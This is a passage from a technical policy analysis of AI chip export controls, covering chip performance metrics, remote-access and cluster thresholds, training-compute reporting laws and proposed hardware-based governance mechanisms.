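In the same rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS asked for comments on a different way to use link speed. It suggested exempting fast chips that could communicate at full speed only within a fixed group of, for example, 256. Traffic between the whole group and the outside would be limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. To enforce this, the chips could identify one another with cryptographic keys stored in tamperproof hardware. The aim was to allow small and medium training runs but prevent large ones.

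The cap would be tight for the same model with 100 billion parameters. Four groups of 256 H200s could each hold a copy of the model and process a quarter of every batch. By the ring formula, each group would have to send 300 GB of gradients per step. Sending them at 1 GB/s would take 300 seconds, after 4.7 seconds of arithmetic.

DiLoCo, which exchanges data only every few hundred steps, would remove much of that protection. With one exchange every 500 steps, the groups would compute for about 39 minutes and then exchange data for five minutes. Rounding the changes to 4 bits would cut the exchange to 75 seconds, or about 3% of the computing time. Anyone drafting a limit that relies on slow links therefore has to assume that developers will use the training method that least needs fast ones.

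### Memory

Neither TPP nor density accounts for memory. The H20 reads 4 trillion bytes a second from memory, more than the H100's 3.35 trillion, so it can write answers for a few users at least as quickly. Its FP16 arithmetic reaches its limit at about 37 simultaneous users (148 ÷ 4), compared with about 206 for the H200. If an operator serves fewer users per chip than the H20's limit, most of the arithmetic capacity Nvidia removed would have been idle.

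The US government responded in April 2025 by requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. Within months, the government agreed to grant licences.

BIS had already restricted memory sold separately. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that added eight entries to the US control list and revised eight others, covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and related software. The memory limit applies to stacks that carry more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Each stack in a B300 supplies 1,000 GB/s, so it would have to cover at least 500 square millimetres to avoid the limit, over half the area of the largest die. Because the limit is per unit of area, buyers also can't avoid it by using more, smaller stacks.

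This limit does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so it mainly affects companies that build their own AI chips, such as Huawei. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, generally seems to remain exportable.

### Raising the ceiling in January 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) combined speed and memory in one test and set both thresholds much higher. BIS now reviews exports to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Exporters of these chips still need a licence, but BIS no longer presumes it will refuse one.

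| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

A chip has to be below both thresholds, so a designer can no longer comply by reducing only one property, as Nvidia did with the A800. Without the memory threshold, Nvidia could have slowed Rubin's arithmetic and kept its 19,200 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Such a chip could read a 120 GB model 160 times a second, and so write up to 160 tokens a second for one user. At the 6,500 GB/s ceiling, the maximum is about 54 tokens a second. The rule does not limit link bandwidth, though the exporter has to report it.

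BIS also added conditions that do not depend on the chip's design. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. Exports may not delay American orders, and the recipient must screen remote users. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, which guards against sellers understating a chip's top speed.

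Only the 50% condition caps quantity, and it still allows a lot of compute. If American customers had received two million H200s, the seller could apply to send one million to China. Those million chips would have about two thirds of the computing power at Colossus 2.

### Why TPP multiplies by the number of bits

Halving the number of bits in each number usually doubles a chip's speed, so multiplying speed by bits gives about the same TPP in every format. For the H200, 989.5 × 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 bits both equal 15,832. A limit on operations per second alone would have become easier to exceed with each shorter format, even if the chip had not otherwise changed.

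| Chip | TPP in 16-bit | TPP in 8-bit | TPP in 4-bit | TPP under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 15,832 | – | 15,832 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The B200 is five times as fast as the H200 when each chip uses its shortest number format, but its TPP is only 2.5 times as high. TPP multiplies speed by the number of bits in the format, which cancels the doubling in speed that came from FP4.

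The B300 is an exception because Nvidia gave its FP4 circuits extra area. The version for eight-chip servers performs 14,000 trillion operations a second in FP4 and 4,500 trillion in FP8, a ratio of 3.1 instead of the usual 2. Its TPP is therefore 14,000 × 4 = 56,000. The slightly faster version in Nvidia's racks reaches 60,000.

Rubin's TPP in 8 bits is more than twice its TPP in 16 bits. If BIS had measured every chip in FP16, it would have missed most of Rubin's improvement over the B200. Using a chip's highest TPP across formats also prevents a designer from lowering the chip's score by neglecting one format.

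TPP is still an imperfect measure of what a developer gains, because it leaves out the speedup in training from using shorter numbers. The meaning of "dense" could also be disputed. Nvidia advertises a higher FP4 speed of 50,000 trillion operations per second for running finished models on Rubin, using hardware that compresses data as it works. Counting that figure would raise Rubin's TPP to 200,000, so a drafter should specify how to test a chip rather than rely on the manufacturer's label.

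### How far ahead the best unrestricted chip is

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best Nvidia chip available in the United States, the B300, with the best one that Nvidia could sell to restricted countries. When that was the H20, the B300 had 23.6 times its TPP. The ratio fell to 3.54 after the United States agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 to approved customers, in return for 25% of the revenue. The H800, which Nvidia could sell under the 2022 rule, gives the same ratio because it does AI arithmetic as fast as the H200.

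Rubin widens both gaps without any change in the rules:

| Best chip available to the buyer | TPP | B300's advantage | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 23.6× | 59× |
| H200 | 15,832 | 3.54× | 8.8× |
| Ascend 910C, for comparison | 12,480 | 4.5× | 11× |

The gap between the best chips in the two countries was smaller than 23.6, because that figure compares only what Nvidia could sell. The row for Huawei's chip shows that a Chinese developer who could get 910Cs faced a gap of about 4.5. For that developer, allowing the H200 narrowed the gap only from about 4.5 to 3.54. The H200 matters more as an addition to supply, because Huawei cannot make enough chips.

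Rubin's 8.8-fold advantage over the H200 also depends on the number format the work uses. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only about 4 times as fast. If a developer can use FP4 on Rubin but has to use FP8 on the H200, Rubin's peak speed is almost 18 times as high.

Cost also matters to a buyer with a fixed budget. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300 provided 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. By that measure, access to the H200 doubled the computing power restricted buyers could get for the same money.

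### Defining a process node

BIS has also restricted the machines that make advanced chips since October 2022. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended those controls to more types of equipment and to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS restricted more equipment in December 2024 to impair certain countries' ability to produce "advanced-node" chips.

A rule of this kind must define "advanced", and a node's name is a poor definition. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how the agency had to correct its definition for memory chips. The 2022 definition used "18 nm half-pitch", a measure of the spacing between features. In December 2024 the agency replaced that phrase with figures from an industry roadmap, including a storage density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.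 But the roadmap described a theoretical chip, and some factories' actual 18-nanometre products were less dense, so the rule did not cover them.

A month later BIS lowered the threshold to 0.20 gigabits. It also extended the rule to any memory die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect the layers in a stack of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors can measure density and count vias whatever name a manufacturer gives its process.

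### Presuming that an advanced chip is an AI chip

Node rules can also help a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, because it always knows which process it used but often cannot tell how fast a customer's chip will be. BIS explains that contracts may forbid the foundry from studying the design file, and that speed is hard to work out from the file anyway. A customer can also have another company join several dies in one package after they leave the factory.

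Since January 2025, BIS has therefore presumed that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The same applies to any logic chip with non-planar transistors. This reaches foreign foundries such as TSMC because US law claims authority over some products made abroad with American technology. The January 2025 rule gave foundries three ways to overcome the presumption:

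- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer qualifies temporarily because it is based in Taiwan or certain other countries and agrees to extra reporting.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and certifies that it contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS certifies the same.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results for all the dies in the package.

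An earlier warning sign, from October 2023, had used 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory. BIS later concluded that smaller chips could exceed the TPP threshold too. The table estimates how many transistors a chip with a TPP of 4,800 would need if it were as efficient as each of these Nvidia designs:

| Design | TPP | Transistors | Needed for a TPP of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
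| A100 | 4,992 | 54 billion | 52 billion |
| H200 | 15,832 | 80 billion | 24 billion |
| B200 | 40,000 | 208 billion | 25 billion |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 336 billion | 12 billion |

The limit of 50 billion transistors fits the A100 well, but even 30 billion is too high for designs as efficient as the H200. Rubin's transistor count comes from AgentWiki. A smaller chip's transistor count would also not fall in proportion to its TPP, because the chip would still need some of the same circuits. Still, designers now get far more TPP from each transistor, while the limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory is due to rise. Raising it avoids catching ordinary processors, which also gain transistors over time. A chip below the limit still needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, but the foundry has less reason to suspect it.

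### Closing the transistor-count route

Huawei bought TSMC dies through Sophgo, which shows why BIS worries about who really designed a chip. In November 2026 the agency withdrew the two transistor-count routes for some customers, in the same rule that set a combined TPP threshold for data centres serving Chinese companies remotely. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the change gives the government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

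The outcome now depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) lists the affected places as China, Russia and other countries of concern, as well as Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Designers there can overcome the presumption only if they have approved or authorised status. The rule targets Chinese investors who set up a company in Southeast Asia, keep each chip below the transistor limit and order it from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

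The change also affects legitimate business. 이 reports that small designers without approved status had been the main users of these routes, and that six of the 24 packaging companies on the approved list are Korean. A node rule covers both phone processors and AI chips, so BIS has to know who the customer is to tell them apart.

### What a node rule still controls

A country restricted to older nodes can make up for slower chips by networking more of them, but it needs more electricity for the same work. Huawei's CloudMatrix uses 2.4 times as much energy as Nvidia's chips for the same work, so a 100-megawatt site running it does the work of a 42-megawatt site with Nvidia's chips.

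China has ample power, so the effect on output matters more:

**computing power per wafer = dies per wafer × yield × speed per die**

Suppose a wafer has room for 60 dies like the H200's and 70% of them work, a yield chosen for illustration. The 42 good dies have a combined TPP of about 665,000. A wafer with room for 80 of the smaller dies in Huawei's 910C, at the 25% yield used earlier, provides 20 good dies with a TPP of 6,240 each, or about 125,000 in total. The restricted manufacturer therefore needs more than five wafers to match the TPP of one H200 wafer, and a better network does not reduce that number.

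Equipment controls affect both the number of wafers a factory can process and the yield. The most advanced lithography machines available to TSMC print very fine patterns in one exposure, but a factory without them needs several exposures for the same pattern. Each exposure takes machine time and can introduce defects. If every additional exposure spoiled 2% of the dies, ten additional exposures would spoil about 18%.

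However, a manufacturer can improve its yield with practice. Raising it from 25% to 50% would double chip output without new machines, so equipment controls can slow the growth of a country's compute but cannot stop it.

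## Writing a limit on clusters and training runs

A buyer can get around a limit on single chips by using more of them. A law can prevent this by limiting the total computing power a company uses in one place, or the number of operations in one training run. A government could also require manufacturers to build chips that cannot work together beyond a certain scale.

### Chips rented abroad

For years, US export rules controlled where a chip went but not who used it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its rules (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even if shipping them to China required a licence. According to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia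 chips* (2026), a US agency was mapping these rentals by August 2026. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them.

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the data centre will give access to a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. The threshold is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips involved. BIS decides applications case by case.

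The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre starts with local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, it needs a licence then, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. Morrison Foerster adds that building American chips into a foreign machine doesn't avoid the requirement, because the rule has no minimum share of American content.

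Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The threshold allows far fewer of the newest chips than of older ones. The table shows the maximum number of each chip allowed, calculated from the TPPs given earlier, and the combined dense speed of that many chips.

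| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the threshold | 16-bit speed (10¹⁵ operations a second) | 8-bit speed (10¹⁵ operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 749 | 1,498 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 300 | 750 | 1,500 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 214 | 482 | 963 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 | 340 | 1,488 |

The 758th H200 takes a data centre over the limit. The slightly faster B300s in Nvidia's racks have a TPP of 60,000 each, so two racks of 72 stay below the limit and three exceed it. Two racks of Rubin chips are enough to exceed it.

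Training a leading model would take far more than this. At 40% utilisation, 758 H200s can perform 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Training DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which the same chips would need just over four months to perform.

The threshold is less restrictive for running trained models. In the published comparison with Huawei's system, each H100 generated 2,172 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1. At that rate, 757 chips could serve about 41,000 people at once at 40 tokens a second each, though a real service would need some chips to process prompts. Because TPP doesn't count memory, a customer who mainly wants to generate answers has a reason to choose older chips. The 757 H200s have a total memory bandwidth of about 3,600 TB/s, roughly twice that of the 85 Rubins.

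An earlier US rule also added up TPP, but over each year. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let exporters send any one recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year under a licence exception, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H200s a year, or about 8,500 over five years for a recipient who used the whole allowance. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November. The new threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time, so a customer can't build a larger cluster under it by adding chips each year.

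### Separate sites and hidden customers

An obvious way around a limit on one data centre is to use several. BIS therefore adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that operate as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing work and copying data. The sites can be far apart as long as they are digitally connected.

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 750 H200s at each of 20 sites that belong to different operators. Each site is below the threshold. The chips at one site have enough memory to train a model with more than 6 trillion parameters, at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, so each site could hold a complete copy of the model. With DiLoCo, the sites would need to exchange data only every few hundred steps. Together they could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. On the trend Epoch AI found, training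 20 copies this way would waste some of that compute, and the model would be about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

These sites probably count as linked while they train one model, but the limit can't be enforced unless someone notices the link. No operator sees the other 19 contracts, and a data centre's ordinary internet connection looks the same whether it carries customers' questions or parameter updates. The rule depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. If a developer spreads its orders among enough suppliers, each of them may have no reason to suspect that the sites are linked.

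A Chinese company could evade the rule more simply by renting through a firm with no visible connection to China, much as Huawei ordered dies from TSMC through Sophgo. BIS requires data centres, foundries and exporters to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. To check the result, the agency would need each operator's chip inventory, as well as information that isn't a property of the hardware, namely who the customers are and what share of the chips each one uses.

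BIS also has to check how customers use the chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. These systems can run on the same chips as language models. If a customer gets thousands of chips for recommendations and later trains a language model on them, BIS can't detect the change by counting the chips.

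Whoever writes such a rule must also decide whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to supplying "companies". Without a licence, a data centre could serve ten Chinese firms with 750 H200s each if every firm had its own allowance, but only one of them if they shared an allowance.

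### Reactions to the rule

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it would close loopholes that China had used for years. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures a day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

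The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule is 132 pages long and that the Commerce Department put it into force without first asking for comments. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

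Lawyers for the industry expect disputes over counting. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites as the main points for companies to consider commenting on. It also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. It advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This would lawfully keep the count down, and it could also help BIS by making the chips that serve Chinese customers easier to find.

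### Earlier and stricter limits on clusters

The November rule avoids two weaknesses in an earlier American definition. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required owners to report any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, if its machines were in one data centre and were linked at more than 100 billion bits a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

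The order did not specify a number format, so the number of B300s a cluster needed to reach 10²⁰ operations a second ranged from about 7,100 in FP4 to about 44,000 in FP16. TPP gives a much narrower range for the same chips. The order also applied only to machines in the same data centre, so an owner could have avoided reporting a cluster by dividing it between two sites.

Some treaty proposals set the limit much lower. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its chips. The American threshold is about 47 times as high. The draft would also ban training runs above 10²⁴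 operations and require monitoring of those above 10²².

The low cap on clusters is meant to support the ban on large runs. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in 18 days but need five years for 10²⁴. A developer with only one such cluster would therefore struggle to break the ban, even without monitoring. Five clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ operations in a year if splitting the run didn't slow it down.

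Inspectors would find it very hard to detect such small clusters. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and draw about 11 kilowatts, too little to be obvious from outside, whereas Colossus 2's computing equipment can draw 946 megawatts. The 757 H200s that the American rule allows draw about 530 kilowatts, which is also easy to hide in an ordinary data centre. To enforce MIRI's cap, governments would need a register of nearly every advanced chip, starting with the factories' sales records, and a way to account for chips that owners report as lost or broken.

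A low cap restricts the size of the model that small hidden clusters can train, as well as the speed of the run. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough to train a model with about 80 billion parameters in the usual way. Anyone training a larger model would have to divide each copy between sites, which requires much more communication than DiLoCo.

The conversion to H100-equivalents also matters more with a small cap. By TPP, 16 H100s equal 4.5 B300s or 1.8 Rubins. By 16-bit speed, they equal about 7 B300s or 4 Rubins. If a treaty did not specify the conversion, two governments could disagree about whether a single eight-chip server was legal or how many of its chips the owner had to remove.

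### Counting the operations in a run

Capacity limits don't account for how long the chips run. Laws in the EU and two American states instead base a developer's duties on the number of operations used to train a model. None of these laws forbids a large training run.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

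California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers that exceed it must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number.

Near the American limit on rented chips, time makes a large difference:

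**time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)**

10²⁵ ÷ (758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.40) ≈ 33.3 million seconds, or 386 days

A company with 758 H200s would therefore take more than a year to reach the EU's threshold and over ten years to reach California's. Reaching the EU's threshold in 90 days would take about 3,250 H200s, more than four times as many as the November rule allows without a licence. The two kinds of limit can support each other, because a cap on chips slows a forbidden run enough to give investigators time to find it.

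The regulator has to rely mostly on the developer's own records. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time, or by calculating the operations from the size of the model and the number of training tokens. The second method usually counts six operations per parameter per token. The guidelines allow an error of about 30%, so the estimate for a training run at the 10²⁵ threshold could be anywhere from 0.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

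Having both estimates helps because they depend on different records. A developer that understated the number of tokens would have to explain why its chips ran for so long. Electricity bills and cloud invoices provide a rough check on chip-hours, but they can't establish utilisation, so a developer could still claim that its chips spent most of the time waiting for data.

### The trouble with number formats

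The EU and California count an FP4 operation the same as an FP16 one. An inspector who knows only how many chips ran, and for how long, may therefore be unable to tell whether a model's training compute exceeds the threshold.

A cluster of 1,000 B200s that trains for 90 days in a 16-bit format at 40% utilisation performs 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. NVIDIA found that FP4 made training on this chip 1.59 times as fast, which would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵. Switching formats would therefore move the same cluster from below the EU's threshold to above it, with no change that an outsider could see.

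A limit on training would be easier to evade if it weighted each operation by its number of bits, as TPP does. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter test model took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations whether the company trained it in FP8 or FP4, and the two versions scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro. A weighted count for the FP4 version would have been little more than half the count for the FP8 version.

TPP is therefore the better measure for a limit on hardware, while a plain count of operations is better for a limit on models, as long as the shorter number format barely reduces the models' accuracy. A treaty with both limits, such as MIRI's, would need a different unit for each and a record of the number format to convert between them.

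### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Counting operations also requires deciding where training begins and ends. When laws with these thresholds first appeared, pretraining used most of the compute. Reinforcement learning has made the boundary harder to draw, because the model generates much of its own training material.

In INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. If a larger run with the same ratio took 10²⁵ operations in total, a developer who counted only the updates would report 2 × 10²⁴.

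California's law counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to a model toward its compute total. The EU's law mentions fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training) alongside pretraining. Both cover work that a definition limited to pretraining would leave out.

The compute used to generate synthetic data can take a model over a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 60 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens, and a larger model with 400 billion active parameters generated 5 trillion of them. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating the synthetic tokens needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so it adds 4 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's threshold, although training alone is well below it.

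The count is harder if the text came from somebody else's model, because the developer may not know how large that model was or how much text its owner generated and threw away. Inspectors in a data centre also have trouble telling reinforcement learning from serving customers, because generating attempts for reinforcement learning uses chips in nearly the same way as generating answers for customers. A company could claim that it was serving customers, and could spread the work across separate sites because it needs no fast links between them.

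A company could download another company's model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and use 2 × 10²⁴ more to improve it. The improved model would have taken 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in total, but neither company would have performed that many. The Commission's guidelines generally treat the second company as the provider of a new model only if its changes used more than a third of the original's training compute. A third would be 3 × 10²⁴ operations here, so the second company would not count as the provider of a new model.

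Clearer definitions can settle many of these disputes. A law can list which activities count, require developers to keep logs of chip-hours and number formats, and assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one model. But it can't do much about a developer who falsifies the logs, and inspectors would need evidence from the hardware to catch the falsification.

A compute threshold can also miss important models. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic counts the same work as the law does, this suggests that California's threshold leaves out some leading models. The EU's lower threshold would cover more of them, along with many less capable models.

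### Checking a fleet by sampling

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's records without watching every chip. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the parameters it was working on. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the parameters do. The developer would separately give inspectors a record of its training runs. Inspectors would examine some chips and check that their fingerprints match a declared run.

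Random sampling makes this practical for large fleets. If a share p of the chips took part in an undeclared run and inspectors examine n chips, then:

**chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips uses 1,000 of them for a secret run, so p is 1%. Examining 300 chips gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. They would still need to examine only about 300 if the developer had a million chips and used 1% of them for the secret run. If the run used 0.1% of the chips, they would need to examine about 3,000.

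The method works only if each fingerprint is genuine and the list of chips is complete. Inspectors cannot sample chips that a developer never declared. They would also need the developer's model and training data to repeat part of a run and confirm the fingerprints. Because these are valuable secrets, inspectors might have to work in a secure facility that both sides trust.

### Limits built into the chips

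Hardware could enforce a limit directly. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues, describes a "fixed set" of chips that can communicate quickly only with one another. In 2023, BIS asked for comments on a similar idea, with groups of 256 chips and 1 GB/s of traffic to the outside.

Such a system would work in several steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key into each chip, in a part of the circuit that nobody can read or copy.
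2. It gives each chip a signed list of the other members of its group.
3. When the chips start up, they use their keys to prove their identities. Each one opens its fast links only to chips on the list.
4. All other traffic passes through a circuit that limits its speed.

The speed limit has to be on the chip itself. If it were in the network card, the owner could install a different card or send data through the server's main processor. The manufacturer also needs a secure way to replace broken chips. At the per-chip rate of unplanned stops in Meta's Llama 3 run, a group of 256 chips would stop about every eight days. Most stops wouldn't require a new chip, but some would over several years, and a careless replacement process would let the owner build a larger group.

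The hard part of the design is choosing the outside speed. The table uses the earlier example, in which four groups of 256 H200s train a 100-billion-parameter model, and adds a group that only generates answers. For training, the table gives the speed at which sending data takes as long as the arithmetic.

| Work | Data each group sends | Outside speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 300 GB every 4.7 seconds | 64 GB/s |
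| DiLoCo, 16-bit changes | 300 GB every 39 minutes | 0.13 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, 4-bit changes | 75 GB every 39 minutes | 0.03 GB/s |
| Writing answers | about 556,000 tokens a second | 0.002 GB/s |

The 1 GB/s cap that BIS suggested is far too high to stop DiLoCo. A cap of 0.03 GB/s would roughly halve the speed of the 4-bit version if the chips had to wait during each exchange, and it would still leave ample bandwidth for text answers. But at that speed, loading a new model of DeepSeek-V3's size in a 16-bit format would take about 12 hours, and services that handle video could become impractical.

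Even that cap would not prevent reinforcement learning across groups, because the groups that generate attempts send back only text and do not need new parameters immediately. At 0.03 GB/s, the 64 GB of parameters for a 32-billion-parameter model would arrive in about 35 minutes. A cap on outside traffic would therefore hinder pretraining more than it would hinder this kind of training.

A limit on group size also has to account for chip speed. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 256 H200s can perform 7.9 × 10²³ operations in FP16. The same number of Rubins can perform 3.2 × 10²⁴, nearly as many as DeepSeek-V3 took. A limit on the number of chips would therefore allow about four times as much computation after one upgrade, so it would be better to limit the group's combined TPP.

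Kulp and colleagues also described "offline licensing", in which a chip stops working, or slows down, once it has used up its permit. The owner must then get a new code from the manufacturer or a regulator. A permit could allow a certain number of operations. An H200 at 40% utilisation performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a permit of that size would last for three months of heavy use. This would let a regulator control how long chips run, which neither a chip limit nor a cluster limit does. But the regulator could not tell from the permit whether 10,000 chips were working on one model or on 10,000 different jobs, unless the permit also recorded how the chips were connected.

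### How close these mechanisms are to use

Several of the necessary parts already exist. To protect customers' data, Nvidia's H100 can prove its identity with a built-in key and check that its basic software is genuine. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software to help customers check where their chips are.

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply, because the speed of light limits how far the signal can travel. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer. These checks would help find smuggled chips, but they would not show who was renting them.

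Complete systems for limiting clusters are much less ready. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, came out of a specialist workshop. It proposes that hardware could report how much compute a training run used and how its cluster was arranged, and could also enforce rules. But it presents these designs as open research questions and calls for more work on making them secure at scale.

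Security is the main obstacle because the owner has the chip. A government or large company could spend years trying to extract a key or alter the circuit that limits traffic, and a successful method might work on every chip of the same design. Seals and surprise inspections could help detect tampering, but they would require access to the building, which built-in limits are partly meant to avoid.

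Nvidia opposes such compulsory controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. Chinese regulators had summoned the company a few days earlier over suspected backdoors in the H20. Supporters can reply that a limit on links does not need remote access to the chip, since the manufacturer can set it before the sale. A buyer would still have to trust that the chip contained no kill switch or backdoor, so an agreement between rival countries would probably require a design that both could inspect.

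Built-in limits would also apply only to new chips. The 200,000 H100s and H200s that Colossus had in March 2025 could still perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, and replacing their software would require the owner's cooperation. An American requirement could not change how Huawei builds its systems either.

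## Estimating how long a limit will hold

Growth in computing power gradually makes up for a limit. How long that takes depends on the gap G, the factor by which the limit leaves a developer behind, and on g, the factor by which the developer's compute grows each year. After t years the developer has gᵗ times as much compute, so it has made up the gap when gᵗ = G. Taking logarithms gives:

**years = ln G ÷ ln g**

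The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A developer whose compute grew that fast would close the 23.6-fold gap between Nvidia's H20 and B300 in 3.45 years. The gap between the H200 and the B300 is 3.54-fold and would take 1.4 years to close, so permission to buy the H200 brings the date forward by about two years.

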